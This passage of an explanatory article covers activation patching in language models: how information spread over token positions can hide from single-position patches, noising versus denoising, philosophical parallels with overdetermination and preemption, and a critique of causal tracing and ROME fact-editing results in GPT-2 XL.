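# Activation patching when information is spread across many token positions

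## How activation patching works, and how information can be spread over positions

Activation patching is a way to find which internal states of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its internal states, or activations, then runs it on a slightly different input and overwrites some of the states with the saved ones. If the output moves toward the one the first input produces, those states carry at least part of what makes the two outputs differ. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Other names for activation patching include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

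Researchers mostly use activation patching on language models, and they often patch one token position at a time. That works well when a single position holds the information. If the information is spread over many positions, patching each one alone can have no effect, even when patching them all together would reverse the model's answer. Whether this happens depends on how later parts of the model combine information from these positions.

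### A grid of layers and positions

Transformers, the dominant design for language models, read text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word or first name is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Each token occupies one token position in the sequence. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, splits "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" into fifteen tokens, including the comma and a marker at the start of the text.

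The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from OpenAI, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector at a position and adding its result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

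A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each position by itself, "without reference to other positions", as Arora (2022) puts it in *Some intuitions about transformers*. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$ a head computes a weighted sum

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head reads from the residual stream at position $j$, and the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one. In a language model of this type $j$ runs over position $i$ itself and the positions before it. The head then adds a transformed version of $r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Nothing else in the model carries information from one position to another. A transformer without attention layers, Elhage and colleagues point out, could only guess the next token from the present one.

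The state of a model during one run is a grid of vectors, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. GPT-2 small has thirteen levels (one before the first layer and one after each of the twelve), so a prompt of twelve tokens gives 156 vectors. Information can travel to later positions and later layers, but never to earlier ones.

The model's computation after a given layer depends on the prompt only through the residual stream vectors at that layer. If a researcher replaces those vectors at every position with the ones from the other prompt, the model continues exactly as if it had been run on that prompt.

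### Three passes over one pair of prompts

The beginner's tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* uses two prompts that differ only in a surname. One is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", and the other replaces Hart with Carroll. After the first prompt, GPT-2 small gives Hart a higher probability than any other name as the next word. Here, the Hart prompt is the clean input, which shows the behaviour of interest, and the Carroll prompt is the corrupted input, which matches the clean one except for a key detail. A patching experiment then takes three passes.

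1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the vectors in the grid.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record how strongly it prefers Carroll to Hart.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the vector with the one from the clean run. Let the model finish from there and record its preference again.

The researcher applies the patch in the third pass. To map the whole grid, the researcher repeats this pass for every cell, 156 times in this case, and draws the results as a heat map. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, or position 5 in one run would not correspond to position 5 in the other.

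The tutorial copies states in the opposite direction, from the Carroll run into the Hart run. Patching one cell out of 156, the vector at the surname in the middle layers, put Carroll among the model's top few guesses and pushed Hart down to rank 1,920.

The method is precise because the two prompts are so similar. Both are incomplete English sentences about a person, and the states that represent these shared features are nearly the same in the two runs. Swapping those states changes little, so the effect of patching isolates whatever depends on the surname. A patching result therefore concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same prompt about the Louvre locates the states that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian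 translation locates the states that represent the language.

### Measuring recovery

To say how far an output moved, researchers need a number. At the last position the model converts its final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, in such a way that the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference of their logits:

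$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\,\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(b)}$$

In one TransformerLens example, GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which John gives milk to someone. It assigns a logit of 18.09 to Mary and 15.35 to John. The difference of 2.74 makes Mary $e^{2.74}$, or about 15.5, times as likely as John, which matches their probabilities of 70% and 4.5%. Over eight prompts of this type, the average difference is about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 for the right name.

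Let M be the logit difference between two answers, here Hart minus Carroll. It is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one if the model gets both right. For a set S of patched positions, recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$R(S) = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}(S) - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If M is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises M to +1.5 has a recovery of 75%. Patching nothing gives 0%. Patching the residual stream at all positions of one layer gives 100%, since the model then behaves as if it had read the clean prompt. Recovery can also fall outside this range, because some components make the right answer less likely, and patching only the others can raise recovery above 100%.

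Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures, mainly because layers add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. A component that raises an answer's logit by two does so almost regardless of what other components do. The same contribution can change the answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as information that the next token is a name.

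The logit difference M can also make a patch that only does damage look partly successful. Suppose a patch carries no information about surnames and only disrupts the computation, so that the model has no preference between Hart and Carroll. Then M is 0, and with +3 and −3 as the endpoints the formula gives a recovery of 50%. Checking the two logits separately usually reveals the problem, because a patch that transfers the clean answer raises the Hart logit, while one that only does damage lowers the Carroll logit.

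The formula also breaks down when the denominator is small. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With one test case in the input, one of 265 positions gave 100% recovery, and no other position did. With 64 test cases, none of 328 positions gave a usable recovery value. The paper attributes the second result to computation spread over many positions. That may be right, but the clean and corrupted outputs were so close together in that setting that the ratio has little meaning. A row of zeros is evidence of spread only if the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs is large enough to measure.

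### Denoising and noising

The three passes above copy clean states into a corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the patched states suffice to restore the behaviour. (Causal tracing, the method behind early work on where models store facts, is a form of it.) Noising goes the other way: it copies corrupted states into a clean run and tests whether the behaviour needs the originals. Its natural measure is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

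$$L(S) = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{noised}}(S)}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not mirror images. They illustrate this with a made-up circuit (a set of components that together carry out a behaviour) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising reveals every part of this circuit, because corrupting either word, the head or the neuron removes the answer. Denoising reveals only the neuron. Restoring just the head's output or just "Peace" has no effect, because the neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace".

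For patches on the residual stream at one layer, the relation between the two procedures is exact. Denoise position 5 alone, and the layer holds a clean vector at position 5 and corrupted vectors everywhere else. Noise every position except 5, and the layer holds the same mixture. The model continues identically from identical states, so

$$R(S) = 1 - L(\text{all positions except } S)$$

Denoising one position tests it while all the other positions are corrupted, and noising one position tests it while all the others are clean. The two results agree if the position's contribution does not depend on whether the others are clean or corrupted, but otherwise one result can be 0% and the other 100%.

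### Five positions that carry one bit

As a small example, suppose a prompt states one fact in five places, say that a review is positive, and the corrupted prompt suggests the opposite in all five. Each position carries the same bit. Let k be the number of these positions that are in their clean state at the layer under study. Assume that the output depends only on k, and that M is scaled to be 0% for the corrupted run and 100% for the clean run. These assumptions don't specify how the later layers combine the five copies.

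In additive spread, the model adds up the five copies, so each position contributes a fifth of the total. In redundant spread, any one copy is enough. In conjunctive spread, all five are necessary. In threshold spread, the output follows the majority, so it switches once three of the five are clean. The recoveries in each case are as follows.

| Spread | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Denoising one position | Noising one position |
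|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 20% recovery | 20% loss |
| Redundant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% recovery | 0% loss |
| Conjunctive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% recovery | 100% loss |
| Majority of three | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% recovery | 0% loss |

Denoising a single position measures the step from k = 0 to k = 1, and noising one measures the step from k = 5 back to k = 4. Neither measures the steps in between. Under redundant spread, the whole effect falls on the step from 0 to 1, so denoising gives a strong result at every position and noising gives none. Under conjunctive spread, the whole effect falls on the step from 4 to 5, so the results are reversed. A researcher who runs both directions will notice either kind of spread.

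Under majority spread, the whole effect falls between k = 2 and k = 3, so both procedures return zero at all five positions. They would also return zero if the positions carried no information. Joint patching, which replaces several positions in the same pass, distinguishes the two cases. Patching all five together gives 100% if the information is there and 0% if it is not. With five positions, single patches in either direction miss the effect whenever the threshold is two, three or four. Redundant spread has a threshold of one, and conjunctive spread has a threshold of five.

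Patching all positions of the residual stream at one layer together must close the whole gap between the runs. So if the gap is large but patching each position separately has no effect, the layer must still contain the information, and the model must combine positions in a way that patching one position at a time does not reveal. This conclusion does not follow if the researcher tests only a few positions, or patches the output of one attention layer instead of the full residual stream, because even patching all of those together might not close the whole gap.

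Real networks have no sharp steps, but the same problem occurs with a smooth curve. If we replace the majority rule with an S-shaped curve centred between k = 2 and k = 3, such as the logistic function of 2(k − 2.5), rescaled to run from 0% to 100%, a single patch has an effect of about 4% in either direction. Many researchers would dismiss that as noise. All five single effects add up to only about 20%, while the step from k = 2 to k = 3 alone adds 47 percentage points. A simple check is to compare the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. If the denoising effects of single positions add up to much less than the joint effect, the positions depend on one another, and if they add up to much more, the positions duplicate one another.

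*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a contrast of this kind. The attention part of layer 18 had no noticeable effect when the researchers patched single positions, focusing on the last token of the prompt. It became a major contributor when they patched all 34 positions at once and averaged the results over 160 pairs of prompts. The researchers attribute this to small contributions at several positions that add up to a large one. That fits the pattern in the table, although one large contribution at a position away from the end could also produce part of the contrast.

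### Which forms occur in practice

Additive spread is the default in this architecture. An attention head takes a weighted sum over positions, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so five copies of a bit each contribute a share to the total. The other forms of spread require a later nonlinearity. If a later neuron's response flattens out at large inputs, one copy may be enough to saturate it, which makes the spread redundant. If the neuron outputs almost nothing until its input passes some level, the spread has a threshold, and it is conjunctive if reaching that level takes every copy.

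In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same distinctions for components of a model instead of positions. Their AND, OR and ADDER gates correspond to conjunctive, redundant and additive spread. They prove that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates. Denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Researchers can therefore sort the connections in a model by running a search in both directions and labelling those found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

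They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary, and then removed connections to check the AND, OR and ADDER labels. Removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one input of an OR gate made little difference. For ADDER gates, removing two inputs did clearly more damage than removing one. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than the other two types. The number of gates of each type depends heavily on the search method, and the sorting only works if the two searches return circuits of about equal size, so the counts are weak evidence about the model itself.

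This scheme has no label for majority spread. Formally, one can build a three-of-five majority from the other gates, as an OR of ten ANDs, one for each possible trio. But a method that tests one connection at a time would find no effect in either direction and would drop all five inputs. A greedy search, which leaves a connection corrupted whenever that does no harm, would discard the first two inputs it tests and keep the other three, so the search order alone determines which three it keeps.

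The choice of metric can also create a threshold that the model does not have. If information is spread additively over five positions, and M is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, each clean position patched into the corrupted run adds 1.2 to M. Patching two positions gives −0.6, and patching three gives +0.6. A researcher who records M finds that each position restores 20% of the difference between the runs, while one who records only which of the two answers the model prefers finds no effect for one or two positions and a complete reversal at three, the same pattern as the table's row for majority spread. The same holds for noising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against such all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work for this reason.

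*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies individual neurons in real models at a single position, the last token of the prompt, so its experiments show how causes combine but not how they spread over a text. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler first-step question, whose answer is Simba. This switched the preference from the final answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, while overwriting twelve random neurons never did. Yavuz measured all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve selected neurons.

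The neurons' effects on the logit difference were close to additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained between 84% and 90% of the variation between subsets, though a subset's effect was on average somewhat smaller than that sum. But for the *Lion King* riddle, one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, switched its preference only when at least four neurons were patched, so no patch on a single neuron would have changed the answer. In 17 of the 28 questions where patching the full group switched the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone. The same set of causes can look additive, threshold-like or redundant, depending on what the experimenter measures and how far the model is from changing its answer.

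### Relays

The five positions above were all at one layer, but information also moves between positions from layer to layer. This is another reason patching a position can have no effect. In the *Alex Hart* example, the tutorial also swapped the first name, so that the text introduced Sarah Hart and later mentioned Alex. Up to about layer 4, patching had an effect at the position of the first name. The effect then moved one position to the right, to the surname, because the model had stored "Alex" at the token for "Hart". Around layers 5 and 6, it moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. After layer 7, patching the first-name information anywhere before the last token had no effect.

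The surname token acts here as a relay position, a token that collects information from earlier tokens and passes it on to later ones. The model needs this relay to solve the task. The last token is a second "Alex", and a head can find the surname that followed the first "Alex" only by attending to a position that carries both names. An earlier head creates that position by copying the first name one token to the right.

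Once attention has copied information to other positions and no later layer uses the original, patching the original has no effect. The information may still be there, because what a layer writes into the residual stream stays unless another layer removes it. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from internal states) may therefore detect the first name at its own token many layers after the model has stopped using it there. A claim that a position does not matter is thus incomplete without a layer. For example, someone who patches only at layer 9 would wrongly conclude that the first name is irrelevant to the answer.

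In a more recent example, *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the effects of exchanging internal states between two versions of a language model, one before and one after fine-tuning, at twelve layers between 2 and 32. Below layer 12, the difference between the versions was spread across positions, and exchanging the states at all positions had the clearest effect. From layer 14 onward, exchanging the states of the text that the model had to judge had no effect in either direction, and the positions after the text carried the difference. In the model Apertus, the text positions had contributed at lower layers, as would happen if information were relayed from the text to later positions. In a second model, OLMo 2, the text positions had not contributed at lower layers either, so their lack of effect at later layers does not by itself show that information moved.

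Relays can help an experimenter as well as mislead one. If a relay position gathers shares from thirty tokens, a single patch on it at the right layer may recover most of the gap, even though no single patch has any effect at earlier layers. At some layers in between, the information can be spread redundantly, with later layers reading both the source and the copy. Noising either one alone may then have little effect, because the other still supplies the information.

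### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew these patterns long before activation patching existed. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Noising one position directly applies this test by changing the state there and checking whether the output changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reviews the cases in which the test goes wrong, two of which matter here.

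In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient for an effect and all of them operate. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown, so by the simple test of whether the effect would have happened without it, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. Similarly, when several token positions redundantly carry the same information, removing it from any one of them can leave the output unchanged, so by the same test none of them is a cause.

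In preemption there are also two sufficient causes, but one prevents the other from taking effect. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. Or Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it before Billy's arrives. Removing the actual cause doesn't change the outcome, because the other cause then produces it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that any test that removes one candidate at a time fails on both structures.

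Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought these terms to interpretability research. Mueller argues that most causal methods in the field assume the counterfactual theory and so fail in the same cases. In Mueller's example of overdetermination, two neurons each raise a third to nearly its maximum. When both are active, the second adds almost nothing, so a researcher who disables them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mueller's example of preemption is backup attention heads, which researchers had already documented. These heads contribute little in normal operation and take over when someone disables the main heads. They usually compensate only partially. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the original effect visible.

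Attention could in principle produce preemption between positions too. Because a head's weights add up to one, a strong signal at one token takes weight away from another token that carries the same fact. If a researcher corrupts the first token, the weight may shift to the second and leave the output unchanged.

Philosophers address both problems by holding the other causes fixed while testing one. For preemption, they hold the backup at its actual value. Given that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was the cause. In a model, this means keeping the backup component at the value it had before the patch. For overdetermination, they hold the rival cause at a value it did not actually have, by supposing that Billy had not thrown and asking whether Suzy's throw would then have made a difference. Denoising one position does this, because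 all the other positions are in their corrupted state. Denoising therefore gives 100% for redundant spread, which noising misses.

Mueller similarly recommends intervening in both directions and counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it brings the behaviour about. This is enough for redundant and conjunctive spread, but it fails for majority spread, where a single position passes neither test. For example, if five children each throw a rock at a thick bottle that takes three rocks to break, no single throw is necessary or sufficient, so the case also falls outside the usual definition of overdetermination. Mueller's more demanding suggestion, a search over sets of components, covers this case.

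It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes will often add up, which leaves each cause detectable. *Representation in large language models (2025)*, a philosophical paper, calls redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks but treats it as a practical difficulty rather than one of principle. These positions are compatible, because a network can hold the same information in many places while each place makes its own measurable contribution. Similarly, in Yavuz's experiments, disjoint groups of neurons could each reverse the answer, but their effects on the logit difference mostly added up.

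Mueller also argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a manageable search, because the missed causes are not a random sample. If models store some kinds of information redundantly and others not, a method that tests one component at a time will repeatedly miss the same kinds. The fact that effects in a network vary in degree doesn't solve this, because researchers usually discard those below a cutoff.

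Five positions have only 32 subsets, but a prompt of 34 tokens has about 17 billion, too many to test them all. Sampling subsets at random can still reveal majority spread. With five positions, one can set four to their clean or corrupted states by coin toss and then switch the fifth. Under majority spread, the fifth position decides the output when exactly two of the other four are clean, which happens in 6 of 16 cases. Under redundant or conjunctive spread, it decides the output in only 1 of 16. Random backgrounds therefore most easily reveal the form of spread that single patches miss completely, which is the main reason to sample sets of positions instead of testing positions one by one.

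## Factual recall: the case that made one position look decisive

The best-known result of patching one position at a time concerns how language models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They concluded that the model retrieves the fact while processing a single token, the last in the landmark's name. Their heat maps show a clear peak at that token. But on average, restoring the state there closed less than half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and later work showed that the size of the peak depends on the experimental setup.

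### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

A factual statement has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in a city) and an object (Seattle). Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that each contain a subject and a relation, and that the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL completes with the right object. "The Space Needle" takes up four token positions, the last of which is "le".

To corrupt a prompt, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject tokens, with a standard deviation about three times that of the token embeddings. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and position at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct object rose, a procedure they called causal tracing.

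Two regions had large average effects across the 1,000 prompts. The first, which Meng and colleagues call the late site, is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. A large effect was expected there because the model computes its prediction from the final vector at that token. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token.

They also patched the outputs of the feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) separately from those of the attention layers. The MLPs had the larger effect at the early site, and attention had the larger effect at the late site. They then restored a clean state at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention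 outputs fixed instead did not cause this loss. The low-layer states therefore seem to act through the MLPs in the middle layers.

Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that early layers gather the subject's name at its last token, MLPs in the middle layers add what the model has memorized about the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The last subject token would then be both a relay position and the place where the lookup happens.

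### How localized the effect was

In the clean runs, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0%. Noise reduced this to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The recoveries below are therefore measured in probability rather than logit difference.

| What Meng and colleagues restored at the last subject token | Rise in probability (percentage points) | Share of the total effect |
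|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 (the best single layer) | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers together | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers together | 1.6 | 9% |

The best single state thus recovered a little under half of the total effect. An appendix gives a lower average probability for the same peak, 15.0%, which would mean a rise of 6.5 points and a recovery of 35%. This may be an error, because the appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP window, where it matches the reported effect.

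Denoising one position is equivalent to noising all the others, so corrupting every position at layer 15 except the last subject token would remove the other 53% of the effect from a clean run. That 53% therefore depends on the other positions at that layer. These could be earlier tokens of the name, or later tokens that already carry information from it.

An average of 47% could describe a typical fact, or it could be a mixture of facts that one state restores completely and facts that it hardly affects. The individual traces suggest that there is at least some mixture. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer for each prompt separately, still at the last subject token, the average probability rose to 19.5%, a recovery of about 60%. (Choosing the maximum for each prompt also inflates the average somewhat.)

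For some facts, the decisive token came before the last subject token. The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered depended on "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" had a slightly negative effect. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. An average over last subject tokens counts such facts as weak effects even though each has a decisive position. In another example, the last token had a weak effect and no other token of the name stood out. Meng and colleagues present these as illustrations and do not say how common each pattern is.

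### Why the window of ten layers matters

The MLP and attention effects in the table come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of only one MLP or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible. They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates over several layers.

Restoring a residual stream state can have a large effect without a window because the state is a running sum, while an MLP output is only one of the additions to it. If ten MLPs each supply a tenth of the information, restoring one restores only that tenth, and the next MLP still computes its output from a mostly corrupted vector. Restoring all ten supplies the whole sum and overwrites the corrupted outputs in between.

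The early site is located much more precisely by token position than by layer. The strongest MLP window was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post on the method, also notes that the trace does not single out one layer that holds the fact. The post found that the site's sharpness varies a lot between prompts, and that the site is less sharp when the model is unsure of the next token or does not need a fact to predict it.

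### What noise, probability and windows do to the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the corruption, the metric and the window in this experiment. They compared two corruptions, adding Gaussian noise and swapping the subject for another of the same token length, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of prompts and patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL.

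Patching a window of five layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token when the subject was corrupted with noise. The peak was hardly visible when the subject was instead swapped for another one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, regardless of the metric.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training. They saw signs of this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Certain heads near the end of the model normally place 58% of their attention on the correct name. If one name replaces the other, these heads still attend to the new correct name. With noise, they place 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring clean states may therefore partly repair a mechanism that the noise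 broke, rather than supply a missing fact.

Another possible reason is that, after a swap, all the unpatched positions contain evidence for the Colosseum, which the one restored position has to outweigh. Noise leaves less evidence for any particular competing answer. But on addition and subtraction problems given to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, though they do not call the results from noise illusory.

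The metric affected how the last subject token compared with the tokens in the middle of the name. Zhang and Nanda summed the patching effects over all layers and divided the last subject token's total by the middle tokens' total.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In both rows, the last token looks much more dominant in probability than in logit difference. With noise corruption and logit difference, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token. This doesn't show that the middle tokens matter more at the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues place the lookup, because the totals include the lowest layers. There, the model has not yet combined the parts of the name, and the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large effect on any task.

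Measuring effects in probability can exaggerate the difference between positions. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −4 in the corrupted run, which is a probability of 1.8%. Restoring the last subject token adds 3 to the log-odds, and restoring a middle token adds 2, so the last token contributes 1.5 times as much. But restoring only the last token raises the probability to 26.9%, while restoring only the middle token raises it to 11.9%, so in percentage points the last token's effect is 2.5 times as large. At low probabilities, each additional unit of log-odds raises the probability by more than the previous one, so a larger contribution gains more than its proportional share.

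The same example applies to windows. Restoring both tokens together gives log-odds of +1, or a probability of 73.1%. That is a rise of 71 percentage points, about twice the sum of the two separate rises, even though the two contributions add in log-odds.

Zhang and Nanda compared patching MLP layers jointly and separately at the last subject token. With Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum of single-layer effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Some of this gap could arise because probability is a nonlinear metric. But the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum across their combinations of metric, corruption and window size, so the layers probably also depend on one another. Patching a window stops corrupted information from re-entering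 between the restored layers, and several layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and interpreting a window's result as the joint effect of all its layers.

None of this makes the early site an artefact, but the original experiment's choices (noise, probability and a wide window) all tended to raise the MLP peak at the last subject token. The height of that peak is therefore poor evidence of how much of the recall happens there.

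### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues supported their account with a second experiment, in which they changed a fact in the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one MLP at a middle layer. An MLP first turns its input into a vector of neuron activations $k$, then multiplies this by a matrix $W$ to produce its output. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. Its key $k_*$ is the average activation vector at the last token of the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that leads to the answer "Paris" and then changes the matrix to

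$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

$C$ describes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the error $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Of all the changes that satisfy this condition, this update disturbs the other stored pairs least.

Edited versions of GPT-2 XL gave the new, false object a higher probability than the true one in 100% of test cases, and in 96% when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true object still had the higher probability in 75% of cases, down from 78% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had found the early site. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

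Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts instead of comparing averages. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J, using windows of five MLP layers. ROME edits layer 6 of this model, and its successor MEMIT spreads an edit over several nearby layers. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could edit these facts too.

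Hase and colleagues found that facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit at that layer. They should have been easier to edit if tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works best there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

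One reason could be that most edits succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most additional variation when they forced the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, the goal most similar to tracing.

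Hase and colleagues tested whether facts are so spread out over layers that any edit reaches part of them, using only the 74 of 652 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result was nearly the same. The layer alone explained 92.7%, and layer and tracing together explained 92.9%. They also found that the window affects where a fact seems to be. A ten-layer window cannot extend below the first layer, so many peaks occur at layer 5, and they move outward as the window shrinks.

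Hase and colleagues offer a defense of tracing. Tracing tests which states carry a fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can make the model state a different one. An edit at one layer may override information that other layers add. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing results can be correct and still be useless for choosing a layer to edit. Likewise, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact where the edit was made.

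These experiments concern layers and provide much less evidence about positions. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, but they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

### What the other words contribute

In the original traces, Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject, so the relation words "is in downtown" were identical in both runs. Patching at those words can therefore reveal information they have picked up from the subject, but not what they contribute themselves, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

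*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes the account that Geva and colleagues (2023) and others developed after 2022. In this account, early attention layers combine the parts of the subject's name at its last token, and MLPs there add many of the subject's attributes. Information from the relation words then travels to the end of the prompt, where attention extracts the attribute that fits the relation. The subject's last token would thus hold a range of possible answers, and the relation would select among them.

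They also report that when the relation follows the subject, the model can retrieve attributes at the relation tokens and at the last token of the prompt. They support this by citing, among other work, *Summing Up the Facts* by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), which argues that the mechanisms behind factual recall are additive. In an additive account, the name might raise the logits of many things associated with the Space Needle, while "in downtown" raises those of cities in general, so both raise the logit of Seattle. A patch at the subject would then recover only the subject's contribution, even if the model works the same way every time.

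*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found additive contributions of this sort in four open-weight models. It used prompts in which a date determines the right answer, such as asking who held an office in a given year. The date acts through two routes. The first changes the state at the last subject token, so that this token already reflects the right year. The second passes information about the date directly to the last position of the prompt, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. Most queries use both routes, whose effects add up, and the balance between them varies by query. Patching the last subject token would capture only the first route.

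The length of the name matters too. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing with 100 prompts whose subject is a single token. In all four models they compared, the token right after the subject had a larger effect than it did with longer names. They suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to build up the information, so it continues at the next token. If so, the decisive position depends partly on how the tokenizer splits a name.

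### Retests on newer models

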